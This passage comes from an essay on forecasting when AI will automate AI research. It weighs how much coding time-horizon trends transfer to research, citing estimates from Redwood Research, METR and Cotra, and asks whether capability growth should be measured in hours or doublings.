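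A harder objection to answer is that much AI research may be checkable too. If so, the right discount depends on what is being forecast. Suppose 80% of research hours go on checkable work, that in 20 months models will be able to do all of it, and that the remaining 20% will still take people as long as before. Projects would then run five times as fast. A forecast of when research reaches that speed would need no discount, but a forecast of when research can be done without people would need a large one for the remaining 20%.

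Redwood Research's post treats the gap similarly. It nearly doubles its estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, it forecasts horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026. According to the post's summary, not much of today's AI research straightforwardly consists of such tasks, but companies might find ways to reorganise it so that more of it does. That possibility supports discounting the coding trend less when forecasting research speed-up than when forecasting full automation.

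METR's finding at Anthropic is the most direct evidence against a large discount. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and thinks the company already has. To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. If both conditions hold, gains in coding are already carrying over to research, and a forecast that assumes almost no transfer is wrong. An eightfold level discount could still be right, because agents can greatly speed people up long before they can complete a year-long project alone.

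### Whether capability has a scale

All this arithmetic assumes that capability can be measured on a scale where "40% of the growth" is meaningful, which critics of these measures dispute. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve. That increase was larger in hours than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. Test results show which model did better, but they don't determine whether hours or doublings are the right scale.

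The size of a growth discount depends on the scale used to measure growth. Suppose the horizon on targeted tasks rises from 10 hours to 40, and the horizon on other work rises from 10 to 20. Half of the growth carried over if measured in doublings, but only a third if measured in hours. Using log-odds requires a similar assumption, that a logistic curve links ability to success on every task. An apparent acceleration could also come from joining two sets of tasks, one short and one long. If the long tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the short tasks do, steady progress will seem to speed up when models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

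The objection holds for shares, but a forecaster can avoid much of the problem by measuring delays in calendar time. The number of months between models reaching a one-hour horizon on benchmarks and reaching it on research work is the same whether horizons are plotted in hours, doublings or any other scale that preserves their order. In the worked example, the eightfold level discount is a constant delay of 11 months, and the 40% growth discount is a delay that grows by 2.4 months with each doubling. Projecting the delay to 2,000 hours still requires choosing a curve, so the objection applies more strongly to a forecast for 2030 than to one for next year.
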